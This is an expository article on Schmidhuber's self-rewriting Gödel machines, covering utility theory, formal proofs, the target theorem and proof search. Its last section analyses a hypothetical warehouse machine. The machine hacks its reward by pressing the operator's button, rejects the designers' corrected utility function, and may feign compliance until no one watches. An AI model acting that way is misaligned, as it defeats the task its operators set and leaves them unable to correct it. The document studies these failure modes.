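# Gödel machines: self-rewriting programs bound by the utility function they start with

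## Utility functions, axioms and programs that rewrite themselves

A Gödel machine is a hypothetical computer program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides about rewrites, but only after proving that the change is an improvement. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the design in *Gödel Machines* (2003) and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a mathematical statement can refer to itself. Schmidhuber wanted the program, rather than people, to invent better problem-solving methods and prove that they are better.

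The designers define what "better" means before the machine starts by giving it a utility function, which is a formula for scoring outcomes, and a set of axioms, which are the assumptions its proofs start from. Utility functions come from decision theory and axioms from logic, and both ideas are much older than the Gödel machine.

### Utility and expected utility

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, and a higher number means a better outcome. Usually nobody knows in advance which outcome an action will bring about. Expected utility deals with this by averaging: multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability, given the action, and add up the results. In symbols, the expected utility of an action A is

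EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) · U(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes o. Expected utility theory recommends the action with the highest total.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker decides whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but has to carry it. Without it, the walker gets wet if it rains and otherwise stays dry with free hands. The table gives two utility functions for the same walk.

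| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, carrying the umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Wet | 0 | 2 |
| Dry, hands free | 10 | 8 |
| **Expected utility of taking it** | 5 | 4 |
| **Expected utility of leaving it** | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 |

Both functions rank the three outcomes in the same order, but the walker should take the umbrella under the first and leave it at home under the second. The choice depends on the sizes of the gaps between the numbers as well as their order. The only changes guaranteed to preserve every choice are multiplying all the numbers by one positive constant and adding another constant to them. A designer can therefore rank every outcome correctly and still write a function that leads to the wrong action.

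Decision theorists usually treat a person's utilities as a measure of preference, but a program's utilities are whatever the programmer wrote. In Schmidhuber's paper, the typical choice for a Gödel machine is the expected sum of all rewards from the present to the end of the machine's life, where a reward is a number the machine receives as input. The designers also have to define what counts as a reward. One of Schmidhuber's sample definitions adds 3 to the total whenever two particular bits of memory, which only outside input can change, both equal 1.

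### Proofs, and what they guarantee

A formal system consists of axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and inference rules, which derive new statements from old ones. The best-known rule, *modus ponens*, derives "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. Every statement on such a list is a theorem. Checking a proof requires no insight, so a computer can do it.

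The philosopher Peter Smith (2011), in *Gödel Without (Too Many) Tears*, warns his students against confusing checking a proof with finding one. Although a routine can check any proposed proof in a consistent system with a modest amount of arithmetic, no routine can determine for every statement whether a proof exists. A Gödel machine therefore has to search for proofs, and the search may never succeed.

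A formal proof makes it certain only that its conclusion follows from the axioms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* has a silly example: all toasters are golden, and all golden things are time-travel devices, so all toasters are time-travel devices. The argument is valid, which means that true premises would guarantee a true conclusion, but its premises and conclusion are false. A proof checker would still accept it, because it checks the form of each step and not whether the premises are true.

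Logicians distinguish consistent systems of axioms from sound ones. A system is *consistent* if its rules never yield both a statement and its negation. A system is *sound*, in Smith's definition, if its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth, so that all its theorems are true. Every sound system is consistent, since two true statements cannot contradict each other. But a consistent system can be unsound, as in the toaster example, where the two premises are false but don't contradict each other.

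Inconsistency is the more extreme failure, because any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Suppose a system proves both P and not-P, and let Q be any statement. From P it follows that P or Q is true. Since not-P rules out P, Q must be true. A Gödel machine with inconsistent axioms could therefore prove that any rewrite is an improvement, and also that it is not. Schmidhuber explicitly assumes consistency in his main theorem, that the machine's rewrites are the best available to it. "Best" is defined by the machine's own utility function and axioms, so the theorem does not protect against axioms that are consistent but false.

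### What a formal system cannot prove

Under Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent system that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements in its own language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that unprovability is always relative to a particular system, contrary to the common belief that the theorem puts some truths beyond all proof. Anyone can make an unprovable statement provable by adding it as an axiom, but the enlarged system will then have other statements it can neither prove nor disprove. The theorem doesn't apply to a few weak systems, such as the arithmetic of addition without multiplication, but a system that can reason about computer programs in general is too strong to be exempt.

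Incompleteness can make a Gödel machine pass up good rewrites. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove to be one, even with unlimited computing power. He isn't troubled by this, arguing that where no proof exists "humans cannot do much either". That seems too quick. It may hold for a rewrite that no reasonable system could prove beneficial, but a rewrite whose benefit is unprovable from one machine's axioms could have a short proof from slightly stronger ones, which people are free to adopt. A false axiom does a different kind of damage, because it can make the machine carry out a bad rewrite.

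Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. (Löb's theorem, a close relative, limits what a machine can prove about another machine that reasons from the same axioms.) The second theorem also gives a purer example than the toasters of a system that is consistent but not sound. In *PA is consistent*, the logician Robert Solovay (2004) starts with Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and adds the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove that it is, so adding this axiom creates no contradiction. The enlarged system is then consistent but has a false theorem, the new axiom itself.

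### A program that describes and changes itself

To prove anything about a rewrite, a Gödel machine needs an accurate description of the program it is about to change, which is itself. At first sight this looks impossible. A program that contained a full copy of its own text would also have to contain the copy inside that copy, and so on without end. But programmers write self-printing programs for fun. The University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, gives one in two lines of the language Python:

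```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a piece of text with a gap marked by %r. The second line fills the gap with the same text in quotation marks and prints the result, which is exactly the program. The program needs no copy within a copy because it uses one piece of text twice, as the template and as the material that fills it.

The recursion theorem, from which the notes take their title, generalizes the trick to any program that needs its own full description as an input. The proof builds a program in three stages. The first stage only writes down a description of the second and third. The second stage reads this description, works out which first stage would write it, and puts a description of that first stage in front. The third stage, which can be any program, then receives a complete description of all three stages. Schmidhuber relies on the same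 fact when he includes the machine's initial code among its axioms. Together with axioms about the hardware, this lets the machine derive what its own code will do at later steps.

A program can easily change its own code because an ordinary computer keeps instructions and data in the same memory, so the program can overwrite an instruction just as it overwrites a number. Programmers have long used this to save running time. In most such programs, the part that makes the changes stays fixed, but a Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its software, including the proof-searching routine, the axioms and the utility function. The program that runs after a rewrite is called the *successor*, and it may have little in common with the one before.

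### The written function and the intended goal

The machine's utility function is a piece of formal text that may fail to capture the *intended goal*, which is what the designers wanted. Suppose that engineers build a delivery robot to bring parcels to the right doors. They use a reward definition like Schmidhuber's, with its two bits, and let a scanner on each doorstep set the bits when a parcel arrives. The formula therefore scores scanner signals, and nobody notices the difference as long as the signals match deliveries. If the robot finds a way to set off the scanner without a parcel, it still receives full reward under the written function. No proof from the robot's axioms can reveal the mistake, because the axioms don't include the intended goal.

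Mathematicians face a milder form of this problem when they translate theorems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of the textbook theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (roughly, one that is bounded and includes its edges) attains its maximum. One plausible Lean version omits the condition that the set contain at least one point, which makes it false, since a function on an empty set has no maximum. Another swaps "there is" and "for every", so it claims only that for each point some point has a value at least as high, which is trivially true because the point itself qualifies. Current software for translating mathematics into Lean accepts both versions along with the correct one, and the standard tests of proving ability take the formal statement as given, so they cannot detect the error.

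So far, the remedy has been to have a person check the formal statement. In November 2025 the AI system Aristotle proved a Lean version of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In the online discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, which Anh Nguyễn (2025) opened, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard first asked for someone to confirm that the formal statement was the right one. The research group Epoch AI took a similar precaution with 68 open conjectures. Where no Lean statement existed, software wrote one, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom compared each with the original problem. The designers of a machine that acts in the world may have nothing as definite to compare with, only a rough idea of what they would be happy with.

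### Correction from inside and from outside

A mistake of this kind might be fixed in two ways. *Correction from inside* is repair by the machine's own rewriting procedure. *Correction from outside* is repair by people or other systems that do not need the machine's approval. For example, they could stop the program, change the formula and start it again. Correction from outside requires no proof from the machine, but someone has to notice the error and still have access to the code.

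The machine should be good at correcting ordinary faults in itself. A slow search routine reduces its reward as measured by its current utility function, so it may be able to prove that a faster routine would be useful. The utility function itself is harder to correct. Schmidhuber lets the machine replace it only if the new function is provably better according to the old one. He gives this rule in answer to the worry that the machine might switch to a "bogus" function full of unfounded promises of reward, and the rule does block that switch.

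The same rule can block a repair. In the umbrella example, suppose the designers intended the first function in the table but wrote the second by mistake, so the machine leaves the umbrella at home. The designers would want a rewrite that installs the first function, which would make the successor take the umbrella. But the machine evaluates the rewrite with the second function, which is still in force when it decides. Under that function, taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 4.4, so the machine rejects the rewrite.

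Axioms raise a similar difficulty. Schmidhuber also lets the machine replace or extend its axioms, and in his example it switches to theorems that already follow from the old ones. This can shorten proofs, but it can't reveal that an old axiom was false. It is therefore unclear what happens to an error in the starting utility function or axioms, since these determine which changes the machine may make.

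## How Schmidhuber's Gödel machine decides to rewrite itself

A Gödel machine may rewrite itself only after proving a formal statement called the *target theorem*, which states that switching to a proposed new program now would yield more utility than continuing unchanged. The rest of Schmidhuber's design serves to find such proofs and act on them, while an ordinary program does the machine's work.

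### The problem solver and the proof searcher

The machine starts with a program p, which has two parts that take turns on the same hardware. One part, e, is an ordinary problem solver that receives inputs from the environment and produces outputs. The designers can use any method they already have for e, even a poor one. The other part, the proof searcher, looks for provable improvements to all of p, including the proof searcher. Each part starts with a fixed share of the running time, but the machine may later prove that a different split would work better.

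Time runs in steps from 1 to T, the end of the machine's life, and the designers need not know T in advance. A string of bits, s, holds the contents of the machine's memory at each step, and Env stands for the state of everything outside. Some stretches of s have names. The hardware counts the steps in *time*, the latest input appears in x, and the latest output goes into y, where it might steer a robot's motors. Three more variables are for rewriting:

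- *switchprog* holds the *replacement program*, the code that would carry out a proposed rewrite.
- *proof* holds the proof that the searcher is currently building.
- *switchbit* is a single bit that starts at 0. Setting it to 1 starts a transfer of control to the replacement program that nothing can stop.

The replacement program can overwrite all of p, but it cannot write to *time* or x, which only the hardware and the surroundings can change. If rewards arrive through x, the machine cannot write itself a reward, though it may find ways to make the surroundings send one.

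In symbols, Schmidhuber's typical utility function, the expected sum of future rewards, is

u(s, Env) = E_μ [ Σ r(τ) | s, Env ]

Here r(τ) is the reward at step τ, and the sum runs from the current step to step T. E_μ is the expected value under μ, a probability distribution over possible futures. The vertical bar means "given", so the average covers only futures that start from the present state of the machine and its surroundings. The sum leaves out past rewards because no rewrite can change them.

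The machine's lifetime, T, may depend on what it does, so staying alive can be valuable in itself. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a robot uses a litre of petrol an hour and has to find hidden depots to refuel. Its reward is proportional to its lifetime, which ends when its tank runs dry, when it falls off a cliff, or after 100 years at the latest. The designers can also choose a different kind of utility function, such as one based on the worst-case reward or the reward per unit of time.

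### Six kinds of axiom

The machine's initial axioms describe everything that a proof about a rewrite might need. Schmidhuber sorts them into six kinds.

| Kind | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How the memory changes from one step to the next | Unless a jump is due, the pointer to the current instruction moves on by a fixed amount |
| Reward | The value of inputs, and the costs of computing and acting | The total reward from step t onwards is the reward at t plus the total from t + 1 onwards |
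| Environment | What the designers know about how the surroundings respond | The surroundings follow some computable probability distribution |
| Uncertainty | Arithmetic, probability theory and the handling of bit strings | The standard axioms of probability |
| Initial state | What the memory contained at step 1, including p | Bits 7 to 9 were 010 |
| Utility | The quantity to maximize | The expected sum of rewards |

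Engineers can write the hardware and initial-state axioms by copying out the machine's specification and code. The environment axioms are harder because they concern a world the designers did not build. Schmidhuber allows these assumptions to range from very weak to very strong. The designers might assume only that some computer program could calculate the probabilities of the next input. They might add that environments that take a lot of computing to simulate are unlikely, or that the current input always reveals the environment's full state, as in a board game with the whole board in view. At the strong end, they might describe an environment they can predict completely. A stronger assumption makes more rewrites provable but is also more likely to be false.

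The designers don't have to know the distribution μ either. In *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, Schmidhuber (2009) lets the axioms place μ in a set M of possible distributions. His sample theorem states that if certain bits of memory and input have certain values, then for every distribution in M, the probability that a particular input occurs within the next 15,597 steps is above 0.998. A proof of this kind has to hold for every member of M, so the machine can prove less when its designers assume less about μ.

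In *Gödel Machine*, a lecture for the website Serious Science, Schmidhuber argues that a machine can use proofs even in an uncertain world. Researchers in machine learning routinely prove theorems about expected rewards in random surroundings, he says, and a machine with the right axioms could do the same. Such a theorem gives certainty only about a probability or an average, and only if the axioms are true, so the robot may still run out of petrol after a rewrite that was proved to raise its expected reward.

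### Building a proof and making the switch

The proof searcher runs small programs, called *proof techniques*, that write the proofs. They can read any part of the machine's memory and do ordinary calculations in a reserved part of it. They also have six special instructions, which are the only way to change *proof*, *switchprog* and *switchbit*.

Three of the instructions available to a proof technique handle routine logic. get-axiom(n) copies the n-th axiom into the proof. apply-rule(k, m, n) applies the k-th inference rule, such as *modus ponens*, to the m-th and n-th theorems already proved, and adds the result. If the rule doesn't fit those theorems, the machine stops the technique. delete-theorem(m) removes the m-th theorem to free memory. A technique cannot add an invalid step, so the machine doesn't need to check the finished proof separately.

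A proof technique can use the instruction set-switchprog(m, n) to copy bits m to n of its working memory into *switchprog*. The same technique can therefore write a replacement program and then prove something about it.

A proof technique can use state2theorem(m, n) to turn an observation into a theorem. For example, it might read four bits of memory and add to the proof that bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at step 7,775,555. The machine accepts this without deriving it from the axioms, because the computation has already shown it to be true. This is useful because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to find out what it will print. But reading some bits can change them. The pointer to the current instruction, for example, moves while the reading routine runs. So state2theorem first tests whether it can read the bits safely, and does nothing if it can't.

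People can also supply theorems through the machine's inputs if the initial axioms include a rule for accepting certain specially marked inputs as theorems without proof. Schmidhuber notes that such help could greatly speed up the search but may be dangerous. It would let people tell the machine something that its other axioms don't imply. However, the designers have to include this rule at the start, and a true theorem that contradicted a false axiom would make the whole system inconsistent instead of correcting the axiom.

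The last instruction, check(), tests whether the newest theorem in the proof is a target theorem. If it is, and enough time remains before the step specified in the theorem, check() sets *switchbit* to 1, waits until that step has passed, and then hands control to the replacement program.

### The target theorem

Written out, the target theorem is

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '1'), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '0'), Env(t₁)]

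The step t₁ lies in the near future, and s(t₁) and Env(t₁) are the states of the machine and its surroundings at that step. The sign ⊕ means that the actual value of *switchbit* in s(t₁) is replaced by the value in brackets. The two sides differ only in this bit, so the left side is the utility if the replacement program takes over, and the right side is the utility if p continues. The formula needs no symbol for the replacement program because s(t₁) already contains its code, in *switchprog*.

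Both sides of the comparison use the utility function u in force before the switch, so a rewrite that changes u must be an improvement as measured by the old u.

The theorem specifies a particular time step for two reasons. First, checking the theorem and making the switch take time, so the comparison has to hold when the switch happens. Second, a rewrite is worth less when the machine has less time left to run. A rewrite that takes 1,000 steps and afterwards saves one step in every hundred saves more steps than it takes only if the machine has more than 100,000 steps left.

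A technique could prove the theorem in two parts. It first predicts part of the state at t₁, for example that *switchprog* will contain certain code and that p will be unchanged. It then proves that if this prediction holds, the left side is greater than the right. The target theorem follows by *modus ponens*.

The machine usually can't calculate either side exactly, because it would have to work out its expected reward over the rest of its life. But it only has to prove which side is greater. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. The faster searcher would find whatever the old one would have found, only sooner, and installing it takes a negligible part of the machine's life. So the machine could prove that switching is better without knowing how much reward either option would bring.

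The example assumes that faster searching leads to more reward. If the searcher never found another useful rewrite, the speed-up would gain nothing and would waste the few steps needed to install it. The machine can therefore prove that the speed-up is worthwhile only if its axioms imply that searching has value, or if the rewrite gives the saved time to e in an environment where e provably earns more reward with more time.

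Rewrites with quick effects may be easier to justify. Schmidhuber imagines an agent that wants to avoid hunger and finds its fridge empty half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to plan the best route to the supermarket, but it could prove that leaving now is better than staying at home. A small rewrite of e would make the agent set off and leave the details of the route for later.

Other target theorems are true but have no proof, or none that the machine could find in time. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) prove in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that whether a change to a self-improving program is an improvement is undecidable in general. Schmidhuber's 2009 paper discusses a related result, Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it ever produces a given output. Schmidhuber argues that the theorem is about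 functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a machine with a limited life meets only a limited number of events. The machine also doesn't have to decide every case, since a proof about one good rewrite is enough. Both points are fair, but they don't make the proofs short, and a finite problem can still take far longer to solve than the machine's lifetime.

### The Global Optimality Theorem

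Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem addresses the concern that a Gödel machine could get stuck by accepting any improvement it finds, just as a hiker in fog who only walks uphill may end up on a small hill next to a mountain. The target theorem seems to allow this because it mentions only one replacement program. The Global Optimality Theorem assumes that the designers have given the machine a utility function that can be written formally and that the axiom system is consistent. Under these assumptions, whenever the machine switches because it has proved a target theorem, starting the replacement program has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce a different one later.

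The proof is short. When deciding, the machine can either set *switchbit* to 1 and run the replacement program, or leave it at 0 and let p continue. If p continues, it keeps searching and will install any replacement it proves better. The right side of the target theorem therefore includes the value of everything p would later find. If waiting were better, the inequality would be false, and the machine could not have proved it.

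That last step needs true axioms and not merely consistent ones, since a consistent system could still prove a false inequality.

An example shows what "globally optimal" means here. Suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 unit of reward per step. Switching to a rewrite takes 10 steps, during which the machine earns nothing. The machine is evaluating rewrite A, which would earn 2 units per step but delete the proof searcher. Rewrite B would earn 5 units per step, but the searcher hasn't found it yet.

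| If p would find B after | Switching to A now | Carrying on and switching to B |
|---|---|---|
| 400 steps | 990 × 2 = 1,980 | 400 × 1 + 590 × 5 = 3,350 |
| 800 steps | 990 × 2 = 1,980 | 800 × 1 + 190 × 5 = 1,750 |

If p would find B after 400 steps, the target theorem for A is false, and a machine with true axioms will not prove it. If p would need 800 steps to find B, the theorem is true, and the machine may install A and permanently lose B, even though B is the better program. The theorem shows only that waiting for something better isn't worth the delay, given the current searcher's speed. It doesn't show that A is the best program that exists, or even the best one the search would eventually have found.

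The machine would do better still with a version of A that kept the searcher. If finding B takes 400 steps of searching, this version earns 2 units per step until it finds B and 5 units per step after the second switch. The total is 400 × 2 + 580 × 5 = 3,700, compared with 3,350 for waiting.

The example also shows why a target theorem can be hard to prove. To justify the version of A that deletes the searcher, the machine must prove that its search would not soon find something better. It may be easy to prove that A earns 2 units per step but much harder to prove a limit on what the search would find. Doubling the searcher's speed avoids this difficulty because the faster searcher can still find everything the slower one would have found.

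Schmidhuber concludes that a Gödel machine will never get worse than its initial strategy. This holds for expected utility, as calculated from true axioms, but a rewrite that raises expected utility can still turn out badly in a particular run. Because the initial strategy includes the proof searcher, which uses some of the running time, a machine whose search never succeeds may do worse than the problem solver e would have done with all of that time.

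Some optimal rewrites would stop the machine from rewriting itself again. In a survey of the history of AI, Schmidhuber (2007) states that the guarantee covers even rewrites that destroy the proof searcher. If the best a machine can do is press the same button forever as fast as possible, it may delete the searcher to save time, which would also remove its means of correcting itself. In a richer environment, the machine might instead invest in its own abilities. For example, a machine with an expected lifetime of 100 years might prove that it should spend 10 of them building faster hardware.

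### Ties, and learning to learn

Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed version of the target theorem, with "≥" in place of ">". The machine may then rewrite itself as soon as it has proved that the change won't make things worse. The Global Optimality Theorem still holds, but it guarantees only that the utility of switching is at least as high as the utility of waiting.

This small difference in the formula could matter in practice. Under the relaxed version, the machine can make changes that don't affect its utility. If a robot's utility didn't depend on how much noise it made, the machine could install a noisier program that earned the same reward. The strict version rules this out, because the machine would have to prove that the new program earns more.

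Both versions deal with a problem that Schmidhuber had worked on since he was a student. A learning program gets better at a task, and a program that learns how to learn gets better at learning. This raises the question of what improves the second program, and so on upwards. Schmidhuber (2026) writes in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* that his 1987 diploma thesis used an evolutionary method to evolve better evolutionary methods, with further levels above that.

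He argues that all these levels collapse into one in the Gödel machine. The target theorem compares utility over the rest of the machine's life, including the effects of every later rewrite. Suppose a rewrite speeds up e but slows the proof searcher. The proof has to account for both effects, since a slower searcher delays further improvements and so reduces reward. Because a single proof covers a rewrite's effects on the task, on the search for further rewrites and on anything those rewrites change in turn, the machine needs no separate method for judging changes to how it improves itself.

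This is also Schmidhuber's answer to the worry that a good first rewrite might lead to disastrous later ones. The machine makes the first rewrite only if it has proved that doing so gives higher expected utility over its whole future. This is hard to prove. If the successor will also act on proofs, the machine has to prove something about what the successor will prove, and Löb's theorem makes this difficult when both use the same axioms.

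### How the search shares out its time

The designers can start the machine with any proof searcher. A simple one would go through all possible proofs in order of length, but every extra bit doubles the number of candidates. Schmidhuber proposes Bias-Optimal Proof Search (BIOPS), which instead goes through programs that write proofs, called proof techniques. A short program with a loop can write a very long proof, so BIOPS may reach such a proof early. The method builds on universal search, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced in 1973.

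BIOPS starts by giving each proof technique w a probability P(w). One simple choice is 2^(−n) for a technique of n bits, so each extra bit halves the probability. It then searches in phases. In phase i, BIOPS runs every technique with a probability of at least 2^(−i), for at most 2^i × P(w) steps each. After each run, it undoes the technique's changes to the working memory. The time limits for techniques of four lengths are as follows.

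| Length of the technique | Steps in phase 10 | Steps in phase 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 128 | 131,072 |
| 8 bits | 4 | 4,096 |
| 10 bits | 1 | 1,024 |
| 12 bits | none | 256 |

In each phase, a 3-bit technique gets 32 times as many steps as an 8-bit one. But each technique's limit doubles from one phase to the next, so a long technique eventually gets as much time as it needs if the machine runs long enough. The probabilities add up to at most 1 because no complete technique is the beginning of another, so phase i takes at most 2^i steps, not counting the time for undoing changes.

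Schmidhuber proves that BIOPS is as fast as the best proof technique, up to a constant factor of roughly 1/P(w), where w is that technique. This factor is about 1,000 for a 10-bit technique and about 10^30 for a 100-bit one. The usual notation for running times, O(f(k)), leaves out constant factors, so it is the same in both cases. A search that is optimal in this sense can still be too slow to be practical. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* reported in 2006 that no practical Gödel machine existed yet.

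If the first rewrite leaves BIOPS in place as the searcher, BIOPS stores the technique that worked and spends half of its time on techniques that begin with it. It spends the other half on new techniques, which may also use stored ones as subroutines. A technique that failed before may succeed later because it can read inputs that have arrived since. The machine can also replace BIOPS once it has proved that a different searcher would be better.

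### Hutter's fixed proof searchers

Two earlier designs by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter also search for proofs, but neither can change how it searches. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes one of them, which Schmidhuber calls HSEARCH. It spends 10% of its time looking for programs that provably solve the given problem within a provable time limit, 10% calculating those limits, and 80% running the program with the lowest limit so far. Hutter proves that HSEARCH takes at most about five times as long as the fastest such program, plus a constant. He could reduce the factor to just above 4, while Schmidhuber puts it at just above 1. The constant grows exponentially with the length of the proof and exceeds 10^32 steps for a proof of only 100 bits.

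Hutter's other design, AIXI(t,l), is for an agent that earns rewards. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes how the agent first searches every string of a certain length for proofs that particular programs never overstate their expected reward. At every step of its life, the agent then runs all the programs with such proofs and follows the one that predicts the most reward. The time needed for the initial search grows exponentially with the length of the proofs, and the agent cannot cut the search short. A Gödel machine that used AIXI(t,l) as its problem solver e could avoid this delay. If pressing a lever brought the most reward, for example, the machine might quickly prove that it should stop the search and start pressing.

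## A Gödel machine with the wrong utility function

A Gödel machine may replace its utility function only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. Schmidhuber relies on this rule to keep out "bogus" functions, and it works well if the old function is right. But if the designers made a mistake in the old function, the machine will use that mistaken function to evaluate every proposed correction.

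### The operator's button

Suppose a company uses a Gödel machine to control a warehouse robot. The machine has Schmidhuber's sample reward axiom, which gives it 3 points whenever two protected bits of memory read "11". The operator has a button that sends "11". The designers intend a press to mean that the operator is satisfied with the order the robot has just packed, but under the axiom the reward depends only on the bits.

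The machine has time for 100 more orders. If it packs them all well, the operator presses the button 100 times and the machine earns 300 points. But the robot's arm can reach the button. If the robot spends the same time pressing it, the machine gets 900 readings of "11", worth 2,700 points. Each press arrives as ordinary outside input, so the machine doesn't have to write to the protected bits.

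Suppose the machine starts by packing orders, and a proof technique then produces a rewrite that makes the arm press the button instead. This raises the score from 300 to 2,700, so the target theorem is true unless waiting would lead to an even higher score. The machine may well find a proof, and the company's orders would then go unpacked. The Global Optimality Theorem applies to this rewrite as much as to any other.

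The designers respond with a corrected axiom that awards 3 points only if a camera shows the operator's own hand on the button. They can send the new code to the machine as an input, since a proof technique can read inputs and copy them into *switchprog*. But the machine must still prove a target theorem before it runs the new code. Suppose it has time left for 100 orders or 900 presses. With the corrected axiom, the successor would go back to packing and get 100 readings, worth 300 points under the old function. Continuing to press the button is worth 2,700. The target theorem would therefore have to state that 300 is greater than 2,700, which a sound axiom system cannot prove.

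A bogus function fails in the same way. The table compares the correction with a function that awards 1,000 points for every reading of "00", the bits' value when nobody touches the button.

| Rewrite | What the successor does | Readings of "11" | Score by the old function |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Presses the button with the arm | 900 | 2,700 |
| Corrected function | Packs orders | 100 | 300 |
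| Bogus function | Leaves the button alone | 0 | 0 |

The machine rejects both replacements because they lead to fewer readings. Its comparison doesn't include the designers' preferences, so changing the proofs could not make it accept the correction and still reject the bogus function. To do that, it would need some other information about what the designers want.

A mistake in the utility function does harm only when it makes the machine act differently than it would under the intended function. If the designers had meant each reading to be worth 5 points instead of 3, the machine would still make the same choices.

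The designers would have had a better chance if they had sent the correction before the machine discovered what the arm could do. A machine that would keep packing orders to the end earns 300 points with or without the correction, and the relaxed version of the target theorem allows such a tie. But to prove the tie, the machine would have to prove that its search would never find a better way to get the button pressed, which may be very hard.

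### Why the old function lasts

A replacement program can overwrite the machine's utility function, because the axioms that define it are part of the machine's code. The function lasts because the machine has a *proof gate*, a procedure that accepts a rewrite only with a formal proof that the rewrite meets a standard set by the existing function.

Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction for the text of a Gödel machine's axioms, calling its protection "evaluative rather than structural". They study a general kind of self-rewriting program and prove that some series of rewrites can turn it into any other program, including one without its original safety rules. Their proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change, so it shows which changes are possible but not which ones a machine with a proof gate would make. They conclude that a safety rule can hold unconditionally only if something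 outside the program enforces it, such as hardware or an institution that the program cannot overwrite.

Hibbard (2012) proves in *Model-based Utility Functions* that, under certain assumptions, an agent will never change its utility function. At each step, his agent chooses an action together with the program that will make the next choice. It picks the pair with the highest expected utility by its current function, and keeps its current program if there is a tie. Another program could be worth strictly more only if, after at least one possible observation, it would make a more valuable choice than the current program would. But the current program always makes the most valuable choice available, so no other program can be worth more.

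Hibbard compares his rule for ties with the ">" in Schmidhuber's target theorem and says that the two results agree. But Hibbard's agent can work out the value of every option, so it gains nothing from a rewrite, whereas a Gödel machine starts with a poor problem solver and little time, so it can gain a lot. A new utility function could therefore come as part of a larger improvement. Before the machine discovers the button trick, the designers might offer it a rewrite that corrects the reward axiom and also doubles the packing speed. The successor would pack 200 orders and earn 600 points by the old function. The machine could accept this rewrite if it could prove that it wouldn't reach 600 points by carrying on. An attacker could introduce a harmful function in the same way.

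Whether a rational agent has to protect its goals is disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that it doesn't, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. Even if this argument is correct, it makes little difference to a Gödel machine. In Schmidhuber's design, the machine compares switching with not switching before it makes the switch, using the utility function in force at that moment. The utility function's permanence therefore comes from the design, whether or not rationality alone requires it.

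### Changes that the old function favours

A machine can sometimes raise its score by changing the function that defines the score. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, expects AI systems to preserve their utility functions but gives three exceptions, all of which arise because the function is physically stored. One is a utility function that refers to itself, such as "the total time for which my stored utility function has the value zero". A machine can best maximize this by overwriting the function with zero. Omohundro calls the example obscure and doubts that anyone would want to build such a system.

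His next exception is about storage. A machine whose utility function takes up a lot of memory could benefit from deleting the parts it will never use. Suppose the warehouse machine's function has a long section about a second button that the company has since removed. The machine could prove that a shorter function would lead to the same choices and free some memory. This kind of change can't repair a mistake, because the machine accepts it only if its choices stay at least as good by the old function. It could even create a mistake if the company unexpectedly put the second button back.

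Other agents can also give a machine a reason to change its utility function. Omohundro's example is a system that adds a desire for revenge to its utility function and lets its opponents see this so that they won't attack. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops the idea with a game between a machine and a player called Alice. The machine promises Alice a reward if she is nice to it. Once she has been nice, rewarding her would only lower the machine's utility, so it wouldn't do it. Alice can foresee this and has no reason to be nice. If the machine visibly gives itself a large penalty for breaking promises, Alice can trust it, and the machine does better even by its old function.

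People could use the same logic to get a correction accepted. Omohundro (2013) argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* that a chess robot would resist a change that made it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. But he thinks a system could agree to a new utility function if it would otherwise be shut down. Suppose the warehouse company will cut the power after 50 more readings unless the machine installs the corrected axiom. Carrying on without it is now worth only 150 points, while the correction is still worth 300, so the correction's target theorem is true.

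The machine could also pretend to give in by installing a successor that packs orders until the company stops watching and then returns to the button. Packing 20 orders would leave enough time for 720 presses, for a total of 740 readings and 2,220 points. If the proof searcher would find this successor before the power went off, carrying on is worth more than the honest correction, and the target theorem is false again.

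The threat therefore works best if the company can inspect the new program and check that the change is genuine. Miller and colleagues require that other agents be able to observe the utility function at least in part. (Hibbard's proof excludes bargains by assuming that the environment cannot read the agent's program.) Miller and colleagues also require that the machine have something to gain from how other agents treat it. A machine far more powerful than everyone around it would have no such reason to compromise, so the company should make its demands early, while it can still carry out its threat.

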